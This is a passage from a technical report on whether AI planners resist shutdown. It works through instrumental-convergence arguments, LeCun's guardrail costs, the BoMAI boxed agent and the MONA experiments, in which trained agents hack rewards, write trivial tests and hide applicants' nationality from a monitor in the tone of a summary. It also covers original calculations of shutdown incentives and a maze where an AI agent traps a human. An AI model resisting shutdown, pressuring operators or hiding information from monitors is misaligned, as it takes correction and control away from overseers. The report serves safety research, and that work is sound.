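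Interiority determines whether the machine prefers to stay on, but not how strongly. Suppose there are three outcomes, each with a probability of one third if the machine is off. If it stays on, it can move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. With costs of 0, 5 and 10, staying on reduces the expected cost from 5 to 4. With costs of 0, 0.05 and 0.1, it reduces the expected cost by only 0.01. Both machines strictly prefer to stay on, but the second would comply with shutdown if resisting added 0.02 to its expected cost.

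Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and one option lets the agent eliminate any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers to eliminate the bad outcome, for an expected utility of 1 instead of about 0.92. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 prefers to raise the probability of the good one, for about 0.25 instead of 0.11. So we can't say which option gives more power, in any sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing something about the agent's goals. This is a problem for an observer who doesn't know the objective, but an engineer who has the planner's cost function can calculate the value of each option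 without ranking them by power.

The prediction is stronger for agents close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option gives any agent higher expected utility, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has serious drawbacks. The theory predicts much less in a world of many competing agents, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. The exception for agents with very good prospects can be important for a cost minimizer, because absolute power can't lower its expected cost by more than the gap between that cost and the lowest possible cost. For a docking robot that has nearly reached its dock, that gap is tiny.

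### How much resisting saves

The argument from one fixed objective is more convincing about survival than about other kinds of power. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that an advanced AI with a goal would probably try to survive until it had fully achieved that goal, but anything else it sought would depend on the goal and its abilities. They define one kind of power as being able to reach a fixed goal when circumstances change. For example, a traveller with money for a taxi can still get to the airport if the bus breaks down. But someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home needs no reserve. A planner whose model contains no random events predicts no breakdowns, so it assigns no value to the taxi money even on a long trip.

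In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that shutdown is a loss under any fixed goal that requires continued operation, so the argument needs no distribution over goals. Clark concedes that this establishes an incentive to avoid shutdown, but doesn't predict whether a planner will resist, because it leaves out the size of the loss. The coffee robot with a ten-step horizon lowers its total cost by 8 if it stays on. It resists shutdown if blocking the switch adds 7 to that total, but if blocking adds 9, it lets someone switch it off and doesn't deliver the coffee.

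## The case that short horizons and designed costs are safe

Russell's coffee robot resists shutdown because its objective covers the coffee and nothing else. Engineers can reply that they choose the cost function and the horizon, and that they needn't choose ones with this result. The reply contains three separate claims:

- A machine protects itself only if someone builds self-preservation into it.
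- Designers can add cost terms, known as guardrails, that outweigh whatever the machine would save by resisting.
- A planner with a short horizon gains nothing by resisting, because the savings come too late for it to count them.

LeCun has defended the claims about self-preservation and guardrails. The claim about short horizons comes from other researchers, and the system LeCun proposes plans over long horizons.

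### LeCun's design

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a machine that plans by model-predictive control. The machine has six modules. A perception module estimates the present state from sensors, and a world model predicts the states a proposed sequence of actions would lead to. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort. An actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

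The machine would learn its world model largely by observation and would predict an abstract description of the future instead of every detail. For a car approaching a fork in the road, it would predict the car's position and speed after the fork and ignore the trees along the way. An extra variable would stand for what the machine can't predict, such as whether the car turns left or right.

The cost of a state has two parts:

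C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Designers write the intrinsic cost (IC), which stays fixed. LeCun wants it closed to learning and outside modification so that the machine's behaviour can't drift. In a robot, the cost's terms would measure things like force overloads, dangerous heat, excessive power use and low energy reserves, which LeCun describes as the counterparts of pain, hunger and instinctive fears. Other terms could make a legged robot prefer standing up, or make people's pain unpleasant to it.

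TC is the critic, a trained network that predicts future intrinsic costs. It learns from past states in memory, each paired with the intrinsic cost that the machine recorded some time later. The critic lets the planner account for costs beyond its last planned step.

LeCun wants the machine to minimize intrinsic cost "over the long run", so his design has it plan at several levels. For a commute to work, the top-level plan might be to drive to the station and catch a train. Each step becomes a condition for the level below to satisfy, and so on down to split-second movements. Nothing in the design keeps the horizon short, so any protection against resisting shutdown has to come from the cost terms.

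### Whether self-preservation must be built in

Zador and LeCun's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which started that year's exchange with Russell, argues that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. It argues that AI systems needed no survival instinct because they never went through the natural selection that gave animals one, and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. The article points to orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals but live mostly alone, and whose females don't seek dominance.

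This is a good argument that a machine need not value survival for its own sake, but Russell hadn't claimed that it would. His robot protects itself so that it can fetch coffee, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records his complaint that arguing about built-in emotions misses the point.

LeCun replied that goals a machine adopts only as means to other goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and again gave orangutans as evidence. That may be true of animals, but a planner that adds up predicted costs has no separate drives of different strengths. If blocking a switch lowers the total by 8, that counts as much as any other reduction of 8.

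LeCun also argued that the AI systems of 2019 were not autonomous. Engineers trained them in advance to optimize an objective, and the systems then carried out their task without using it, so they could not depart from what they had learned. According to LeCun, nobody yet had a good design for a machine that could devise new strategies for achieving an objective in the real world. But the 2022 paper proposes such a machine, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

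The 2022 design also includes some things that LeCun had expected designers to leave out. According to a magazine article quoted in the exchange, he told the BBC that people would not build robots with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. But the 2022 list of costs includes low energy reserves, and Meta's account of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, adds damage to the agent.

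Costs for energy use and collisions don't necessarily make a robot resist being switched off. A robot that is off draws no power and seldom collides with anything, so if these are the only costs, being off may minimize them. But a cost for damage would give the robot a reason to avoid being dismantled, and a cost for low battery charge would give it a reason to protect its access to a charger.

Turner later wrote, in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, that both sides should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given a particular environment and particular beliefs about the machine's objective. But LeCun was talking about an objective that designers write themselves, so what matters is whether they can write a good one.

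Bengio, who moderated the 2019 exchange, has since argued against giving AI systems goals at all. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post on his disagreement with LeCun, quotes an account of his remarks at a summit in Delhi. According to that account, he wants AI systems to make predictions without any goal, because goals could bias them dangerously by giving them drives and desires. LeCun's design instead gives the system an explicit goal and relies on people to specify it well.

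### Guardrail costs

In the 2019 exchange, LeCun wrote that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to leave out the brakes. He added that designers should have a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appears. If these safeguards failed, he thought a second machine built only to neutralize the first would win, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

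Since 2023, LeCun has presented this approach in talks as "objective-driven AI". The machine gets a task objective, which measures progress on what people have asked for, and guardrail objectives, which its plans must also keep low. Similarly, in Meta's account of the 2022 design, the intrinsic cost measures violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints, among other things.

If a planner runs for a limited number of steps with bounded costs, resisting can lower its total cost by only a limited amount, so a designer can always set a penalty that exceeds the saving. Making that penalty apply to every form of resistance is harder.

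Zador's force field is an unintended example of this. If a guardrail penalizes only harm to people, the lowest-cost plan may be to put a force field around the switch. Designers could instead penalize every step on which the robot is still running after a shutdown command. That would penalize a robot that uses the force field, but not one that keeps people from giving the command. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective.

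Russell cited Facebook as evidence that competent designers get objectives wrong. LeCun had mentioned that the company had stopped maximizing clicks years earlier, and Russell replied that it stopped because the objective was wrong. LeCun found this unremarkable, because nobody can predict every effect of an objective, so people must be able to update objectives and should do so whenever problems appear.

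Both had a point, but Facebook's engineers could change their ranking system's objective without the system trying to stop them. A planner whose model includes such changes compares plans using its current cost function, and changing that function usually leads to outcomes that score worse on it. Adding guardrails later therefore works only if the planner doesn't already resist correction.

LeCun's two proposals also partly conflict. In 2019 he wanted objectives that people can update quickly, but the 2022 paper proposes an intrinsic cost that nobody can modify. The trainable critic partly reconciles them, since LeCun had said in 2019 that a machine's objective needs a trainable part so that its handlers can teach it. But training the critic doesn't correct a faulty guardrail in the intrinsic cost.

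Bengio worried that a future AI system might foil attempts to set its objective, and LeCun suggested using equally powerful AI systems to set it. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real images from those that another network, the generator, produces. Bengio replied that such learned evaluators tend to be biased, and that optimizing a generator against a fixed discriminator doesn't work because the generator ends up producing only one kind of output. A planner could exploit a learned guardrail in a similar way. If the guardrail rates a few dangerous states as safe, a search for the lowest cost is likely to find them.

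The fixed terms also depend on learning, since they act on states that learned modules describe. A force sensor gives a fixed term a definite quantity to measure. But a fixed term that penalizes human pain would have to detect it in a learned description, and the designers don't know what form that description will take when they write the term. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that the design might lead to AI that people can control, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost.

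Two further features of the 2022 design could weaken a guardrail even if its formula were perfect. First, the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of fixed terms, but the configurator sets the weights so that the machine can concentrate on different subgoals. If the configurator can lower a guardrail's weight to zero, it can disable the guardrail. Second, the machine has a fast mode, in which a policy trained to imitate the planner's past choices acts without using the world model or the cost. In that mode, a guardrail affects behaviour only through the examples the policy learned from. Designers could fix the weights of the guardrail terms and check the fast policy's actions against the guardrails, but they would have to add both to the design.

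### A bounded episode in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives the most detailed formal argument for a short horizon. It describes a reinforcement learning agent called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and proves that under certain assumptions the agent eventually has no incentive to gain power over the outside world.

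BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI chooses actions only to maximize the total reward of the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

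The argument depends on both the bounded episode and the sealed room. If the episode lasted an hour but the computer had an internet connection, BoMAI could hire someone to take over the source of its rewards within twenty minutes, then collect high rewards for the other forty. If the room were sealed but BoMAI also maximized rewards from later episodes, it could persuade the operator to do something outside on Monday evening that would increase Tuesday's rewards. With both restrictions, nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until all the rewards it is maximizing are final.

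Cohen and colleagues point out, however, that the rewards remain in the computer's memory after the episode. BoMAI learns its model of the world from experience, and it might mistakenly come to believe that its true reward is whatever number the memory holds, even if someone changes that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits all of BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does. With this belief, BoMAI would have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process that alters the memory.

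To rule out such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models that use little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β to the power ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, three extra cells reduce the starting weight by a factor of a thousand, other things being equal. A model can use unlimited memory between episodes, so a correct model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and work out afterwards what happened there. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's rewards has to use memory to track those events during the episode.

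The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of this dangerous kind needs more memory than a correct model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI will eventually and permanently stop using dangerous models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The evidence for the assumption is modest. Among programs that scored above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment.

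The theorem holds only in the limit and sets no bound on how long BoMAI takes to become safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, since it has to simulate the entire world under many models.

The result is about power outside the room and doesn't make BoMAI indifferent to interruption. If 40 steps remain and BoMAI expects an average reward of 0.5 per step, opening the door would lose it 20 in expected reward. It therefore has a reason to keep the operator from pressing the button, whether by interesting, misleading or threatening them. Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail and think it isn't very dangerous, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat a threat by doing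 nothing after leaving. This seems right as long as the operator actually does nothing. The bounded episode does remove any reason for BoMAI to prevent people from switching it off after the episode ends.

### Three experiments with short-sighted training

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested short horizons experimentally at Google DeepMind, using a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize total reward over an episode. MONA instead trains it to choose each action to maximize the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which estimates how useful the action will be later. Approval serves the same purpose as a terminal cost, except that it must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

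The experiments test multi-step reward hacking, not shutdown. An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly by doing something its designers don't want, and the hack is multi-step if it needs at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. Blocking an off switch now to collect rewards later has the same structure, so the results are indirect evidence about it. In each experiment, the two kinds of training used the same rewards and approval and differed only in their time horizon.

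In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The experiment used 1,149 problems, 649 of them for training. The code's score was the fraction of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for every character. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage, and this score counted a tenth as much as the code's.

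After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, all its tests used a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. This code passed every test and reduced the length penalty by 0.016 compared with calling Python's sorting function. The MONA agent called the function. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the reward measured in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent had no reason to write trivial tests, because they would have raised its reward only at the next step of the task.

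The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent summarized each application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right answer 70% of the time and nationality always did. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary.

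With ordinary training, the agent scored above 0.4 while its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score stayed at about 0.4 and didn't depend on nationality.

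The monitor contributed little to these results. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so the monitor rewarded references to nationality, but the agent with ordinary training still hid the information in its tone.

The third experiment is the most relevant to planners, because the agent computed its actions by value iteration, with a horizon that the researchers could set. On a grid, usually four squares by four, the agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The researchers wanted one box in the hole, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Even if this took all 50 steps, the agent would earn 1.5, more than it could earn with one box.

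With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon increased, it blocked the camera more often. Blocking the camera is the closest analogue in the study to resisting shutdown, since the camera would have stopped the agent. But the camera reacts to the agent's own success, not to a person who wants it to stop. The approval also came from a policy that already behaved as intended.

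In all three experiments, the researchers designed a shortcut to be worth taking. They also built an auction in which two agents could collude, but ordinary training never produced stable collusion, so they couldn't test whether MONA prevents it. The language-model experiments had only two steps per episode.

The protection failed in a further test with the loan applications. The researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model decided each loan from the agent's summary. The agent still optimized only one step, but it went back to hiding the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, because approval now depended on the resulting loan decisions.

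MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. The coding agent could have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Likewise, a one-step planner will block its off switch if doing so immediately lowers its cost or if the overseer approves.

### What short horizons cost in ability

MONA excludes strategies that people don't understand, whether harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and realized how good it was only after the game. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In 2025 the researchers advised against training current systems this way because they thought the risks were still small enough for monitoring to handle.

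The grid experiment shows the same trade-off. Without approval, agents with short horizons couldn't get a box into the hole. With very inaccurate approval, agents needed longer horizons to do well, and longer horizons made hacking more likely.

Better approval reduces the loss of ability. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the value of the expert's policy from the next state onwards. If approval equals the value of the best possible policy, the agent behaves optimally, like a one-step planner with a perfect terminal cost, but this includes any hacks the best policy for that reward would use. The researchers therefore want approval to come from someone who understands why an action is useful. They warn that even consulting a prediction market could go wrong, since traders in the loan example might notice the hidden nationality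 and correctly forecast a high reward without saying why.

BoMAI has different drawbacks. It can answer questions, but it can't drive a truck or do anything else that requires contact with the outside world during an episode. Its operator also rewards answers for being convincing, so the answers are only as reliable as the operator's judgement.

A moderately longer horizon might safely recover some of the lost ability. In a version of the grid with four partly transparent boxes, the researchers varied how many boxes it took to block the camera. The more boxes it took, the further ahead the agent could plan without hacking. To choose a horizon this way, designers would have to know how many steps the shortest harmful plan takes, and they usually don't.

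Performance also does not always improve with a longer horizon. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that is better over the first two steps is much worse over all three.

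## Whether the count survives a finite horizon

Designers who rely on a short horizon need to know whether the tendency to avoid shutdown depends on an infinite one. The shutdown theorem of Turner and colleagues uses the long-run average, whereas a planner that adds up cost over H steps also counts the cost of the states it passes through before it settles. The calculations below are original to this report and apply the definitions directly to a nine-state environment, which is small enough to check by hand.

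### A corridor and four parking places

A robot at a starting point can switch itself off in one step. Otherwise it goes down a corridor of three states, C1, C2 and C3, and then enters one of four parking places, P1 to P4, where it stays. It can't wait at the start, stop in the corridor or turn back.

If the robot switches off, its total cost over H steps is H · c(off). If it sets out and H is greater than 3, the lowest total it can achieve is

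c(C1) + c(C2) + c(C3) + (H − 3) · m

where m is the cost of the cheapest parking place. The cost of the start never matters, because the sum begins with the state at step 1.

Suppose one of the nine states costs 1 per step and the others cost nothing. If the costly state is one of the three in the corridor, staying on costs 1 and switching off costs 0. If it is Off, staying on is cheaper. If it is a parking place, the robot can park somewhere else, so both totals are 0. Both are also 0 if it is the start. Switching off is therefore cheaper in three placements and staying on in one. If we compare long-run averages instead, switching off is cheaper in none and staying on is still cheaper in one, because a one-time cost in the corridor doesn't affect the average.

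Suppose one state is free and all the others cost 1. Switching off costs less only if Off is the free state. Staying on costs less in seven placements, because the robot saves 1 by setting out if one of the three corridor states is free, and H − 3 if one of the four parking places is free. If cost is measured as a long-run average, the three corridor placements become ties, so switching off costs less in one placement and staying on costs less in four.

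The table gives the counts for any number of costly states, each costing 1 per step, when H is greater than 3. Arrangements in neither column are ties.

| Costly states | Arrangements | Sum: off cheaper | Sum: on cheaper | Average: off cheaper | Average: on cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 36 | 18 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 84 | 46 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 4 | 126 | 66 | 56 | 1 | 56 |
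| 5 | 126 | 56 | 70 | 4 | 69 |
| 6 | 84 | 28 | 56 | 6 | 52 |
| 7 | 36 | 8 | 28 | 4 | 22 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

Under the average, staying on leads in every row, as the theorem requires. Under the sum, it leads only when at least five of the nine states are costly. So the shutdown result does not always carry over to summed cost. Here it fails when costs are rare penalties and holds when they are high almost everywhere but a few goals. A cost function that penalizes only collisions and overheating resembles the upper rows, while one that adds a cost for every step until the coffee arrives resembles the lower ones.

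A longer horizon doesn't change the upper rows. With one costly state, the score is three to one at both H = 4 and H = 4 million, and at every discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1. Three placements that tie under the average become wins for switching off as soon as γ falls below 1. Turner and colleagues left open whether the shutdown result extends to discount rates near 1, and these counts show that it can't without some further condition.

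The reversal resembles the one that Tarsney found between agents with one bad outcome to avoid and agents with one good outcome to reach, but the cause is different. In Tarsney's decision trees, only the final outcome has a value, so the route doesn't affect how good a plan is. In the corridor, every plan for staying on passes through the same three states, so a penalty on any of them counts against all four parking places.

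### Costs of many sizes

Real costs usually take more than two values. Tarsney suggests that one could calculate exact probabilities by drawing each outcome's utility independently from a uniform distribution, and leaves that exercise to others. For the corridor it is short. Let each state's cost be an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. The best plan that stays on then has some average cost per step between 0 and 1, and the probability that Off costs more than this is 1 minus that average. The expected cost of a corridor state is 1/2, and the expected cost of the cheapest of four parking places is 1/5. For any H of at least 3, the probability that staying on is cheaper is therefore

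1 − [3 · 1/2 + (H − 3) · 1/5] / H = 0.8 − 0.9/H

The probability is 50% at H = 3, 57.5% at H = 4, 71% at H = 10 and 79.1% at H = 100, approaching the 80% found for the long-run average. With these costs, the tendency survives a finite horizon in a weaker form. Its strength depends on how much of the horizon the robot spends in the corridor. A corridor of 30 states with a horizon of 40 steps also gives 57.5%, and if the corridor is at least as long as the horizon, the probability is exactly 50%.

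The result changes when the costs are very unequal. Assign the nine states the costs 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 100 million, in any order. With a horizon of 4 to 10 steps, the robot does better to switch off whenever any corridor state costs more than Off, because one step there costs more than all the steps spent off. The same is true when all four parking places cost more than Off. Together these cases make up 211 of every 280 arrangements, or about 75%, but Off has the best long-run average in only 20%. Total cost over the horizon and long-run average cost agree on every arrangement only once the horizon exceeds about 12.3 million steps. If the nine costs are the whole numbers from 1 to 9, the two criteria agree from H = 22.

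This affects the conjecture by Turner and Tadepalli that, under "rather mild conditions", a tendency found in the limit already appears after some finite time. If no two states have the same cost, a summing planner in the corridor approaches the choice of an average-optimal agent as the horizon grows. But no single finite time works for all costs, because for any horizon some costs are so unequal that most of their arrangements still favour switching off. The conjecture would at least have to limit how unequal the costs can be, or allow the required time to depend on them.

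### When the robot can stay on at once

The original argument fails here because the corridor delays parking until step 4, while switching off takes effect at step 1. If the robot can reach some places immediately and remain in them, the argument works at every horizon.

Suppose that n live states each take one step to enter, just like Off, and that the robot can stay in any of them. Take a cost function that makes switching off the only lowest-cost plan over H steps. Since staying in live state i costs H · c(i) and switching off costs H · c(off), Off must cost less than each of the n live states. Now swap the costs of Off and live state i. Staying in state i then costs what switching off cost before, and switching off costs more than that, so the robot stays on.

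There is one such swap for each of the n states. After a swap, the state with the lowest cost among these n + 1 is the one that exchanged its cost with Off, so we can tell which swap took place and undo it. Two different swaps therefore never produce the same cost function, as Turner and Tadepalli's n-to-one count requires. So in every orbit, at least n times as many arrangements favour staying on as favour switching off. Any other plans the robot has for staying on can only increase this ratio.

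If the robot could enter any of the four parking places directly from the start, at least four times as many arrangements would favour staying on as shutting down, even for a planner that looks only one step ahead (H = 1). A short horizon removes this tendency only if the alternatives to shutdown take more steps to reach than the planner looks ahead.

The claim in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* about shutdown at every discount rate is wrong because the agent has to leave the entrance to the left-hand room after one step. The claim would be correct if the agent could stay there.

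A small change to the corridor, letting the robot wait at the start for any number of steps, has the same effect. With one costly state, switching off has strictly lower cost in no placement and staying on has lower cost in one. With one free state, switching off has lower cost in one placement and staying on in eight. Waiting counts as staying on only if shutdown needs the robot's cooperation, so this version isn't necessarily more realistic, even though many robots can stand still. If a person will press the switch at the next step unless the robot intervenes, standing still leads to Off, and the robot incurs the cost of any steps it takes to prevent that.

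Making shutdown slower also helps restore the count. Suppose that switching off requires a procedure with three states, such as parking the arm, closing the valves and saving the data. Each step of the procedure then matches a step of the corridor. With one costly state and H above 3, staying on has a lower cost in four placements of that state, and switching off has a lower cost in three. The majority is narrow, but it favors staying on, as the theorem about equal timing predicts.

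### Scoring only the final state

A planner that scores only the state at step H ignores the corridor's costs, as the long-run average does. The count then depends on how many live states the robot can be in at that step. At H = 2 the only one is C2. Swapping the costs of C2 and Off turns every arrangement that favours switching off into one that favours staying on, and vice versa, so the two groups are the same size and the tendency vanishes. The same is true at H = 1 and H = 3. From H = 4 the robot can be in any of four parking places, and the count is at least four to one.

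With uniform costs and a planner that scores only the final state, the probability that staying on has the lower cost rises from 50% at H = 3 to 80% at H = 4. For the planner that sums costs, it is only 57.5% at H = 4. Scoring only the final state produces the full tendency as soon as the planner can reach the parking places within its horizon. The 1,000-step planner in Montezuma's Revenge has such a strong tendency for the same reason.

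Counting the states within reach at a given step is close to an older measure of control called empowerment. In a deterministic world, an agent's empowerment over n steps is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach in that time. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues criticize this measure because the choice of n is arbitrary and the measure does not depend on the agent's discount rate. They also give an example in which empowerment differs between odd and even n however large n gets, so it has no limit.

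These are good reasons not to use empowerment as a general definition of power. But for a planner that scores only step H, n is not arbitrary, and the planner's behaviour can be odd in the same way. Suppose a robot that stays on must shuttle between a hub and any of four rooms, and starts by entering the hub. It is in the hub at every odd step and can be in any of the four rooms at every even step. The planner then has no tendency to stay on at H = 9 but a four-to-one tendency to stay on at H = 10.

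Another example in the appendix compares two environments with the same number of reachable states at every step. In the first, the agent can choose its intermediate and later states independently. In the second, its choice of intermediate state determines the later one. Empowerment is equal in both, but POWER is higher in the first for most reward functions, so a count of final states misses the effect of this independence. A planner that sums cost over the steps also benefits from the independence because it can pick a low-cost state at each step, but a planner that scores only the last step does not.

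### A cut-off compared with a discount

With uniformly distributed costs and a corridor of three states, staying on has the lower cost with probability 0.5 + 0.3γ³ for an agent with discount rate γ and no cut-off. With a corridor of 30 states, the probability is 0.5 + 0.3γ³⁰. The table compares each horizon with the discount rate whose weights add up to the same number of steps.

| Horizon H | Matching γ | 3 states, cut-off | 3 states, discount | 30 states, cut-off | 30 states, discount |
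|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 | 50% | 58.9% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 71% | 71.9% | 50% | 51.3% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 79.1% | 79.1% | 71% | 72.2% |

The two methods give similar results unless the cut-off falls at or before the end of the corridor. Even then, the difference is often small when costs vary everywhere, because nearby costs usually determine the result regardless of distant ones.

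The difference is largest when the nearby costs are equal. Suppose P1 is free and every other state costs 1. For a planner with a cut-off at H = 3, switching off and setting out both cost 3, so it is indifferent. An agent with γ = 0.01 strictly prefers to set out. The advantage is only about one hundred-millionth of a unit, but it decides the choice because the plans are otherwise equal. If moving cost an extra millionth, the agent would switch off instead. A low discount rate thus leaves an incentive that a small cost can outweigh, whereas a cut-off that falls before the parking places removes the incentive.

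Planners can also be short-sighted because they don't know which plans are available. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at a fork. On the left, half of its possible actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that learns by trying random actions will soon learn how to reach both final states on the left but only one on the right. This agent can therefore do more on the left, even though for most objectives an optimal agent has more POWER on the right.

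The appendix describes such agents by replacing the best possible policy in the definition of POWER with the best policy the agent knows. For uniform rewards and γ = 1, the POWER at the fork is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that can reach three of the five final states, and 5/6 for one that can reach all five.

The corridor robot behaves in the same way if its search has found only the route to P1. With uniform costs, the probability that staying on appears to have the lower cost is then 50% at every horizon, including an unlimited one. The probability is the same for a robot that has found routes to all four parking places but has a horizon of H = 3. A longer horizon would give this second robot a tendency to stay on but wouldn't affect the first, whereas a better search algorithm would give only the first robot that tendency. An engineer can therefore strengthen the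 tendency by improving the search while keeping H fixed.

### POWER in a maze at two discount rates

The most detailed published calculations of how POWER changes with far-sightedness use discount rates rather than finite horizons. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) computed POWER in small grid mazes using POWERplay, software released by their company, Gladstone AI. Their main maze has 31 open cells in a seven-by-seven grid, and each reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1.

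For one agent with γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at local junctions, where it could step in several directions. For far-sighted agents it was highest near the centre of the whole maze. Harris and Suo describe instrumental value as more concentrated for agents with longer horizons. This is true of where the highest values lie, but the differences between neighbouring cells become small. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step each way, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of rewards. At γ = 0.99, two neighbouring cells in a single-agent maze can therefore differ by no more than 0.01. A map that colours the lowest value blue and the highest yellow doesn't show how small these differences are.

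Harris and Suo then put two agents in the maze, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. They computed the human agent's best policies over many reward functions, treating the AI as part of a fixed environment. They then held these policies fixed and computed the AI's best responses. The two agents' rewards were statistically independent, so any conflict between them came from the maze rather than from opposed goals.

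They calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions, then the correlation between the two agents' POWER across those combinations. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They did this both with agents that could share a cell and with agents that blocked each other's way.

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
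| Agents block each other | −0.45 | −0.45 |

When the agents could share a cell, the correlation was less negative for the far-sighted pair than for the short-sighted pair. Blocking them from sharing a cell made it more negative for the far-sighted pair and less negative for the short-sighted pair, leaving it the same at both discount rates. The short-sighted pair's correlation became less negative because both agents lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so both did better apart. These figures do not show that looking further ahead makes conflict worse overall.

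The change in the far-sighted case came from one strategy. An AI agent in the right position could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right corner. The AI's POWER was highest in exactly those states where it was two steps from closing the exit and the human was in one of two vulnerable cells. This advantage did not appear at γ = 0.1. Harris and Suo report that it emerged "fairly abruptly" somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they noticed this while preparing their figures and don't publish the data.

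Trapping another agent resembles resisting shutdown more closely than reaching a central cell does, because trapping and resisting both use up steps now to prevent interference later. However, the maze has no off state, and POWER is an average over random rewards, so the calculations don't measure how often an agent would choose to block the exit. They do fit the pattern in the corridor, where an option that takes several steps to produce a benefit adds little until the agent gives enough weight to later steps. At γ = 0.9 the weights add up to ten steps, roughly the length of a walk across this maze. In a larger maze, or with a longer route to the exit, the blocking strategy would probably appear only at a higher γ.

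## When one given planner resists shutdown

Whether a planner with one known cost function resists shutdown depends on how the total cost of complying compares with the lowest total cost of staying on. The condition below, the robot example and the horizons calculated from it are original to this report.

### The resistance condition

Suppose a person is about to switch a planner off, and the planner's model predicts this correctly. If the planner complies, it is off from step 1 to step H, and its total cost is H · c(off). Let R(H) be the lowest total over the same H steps of any plan that prevents this shutdown, including the steps it takes to block the switch. The planner resists if

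R(H) < H · c(off)

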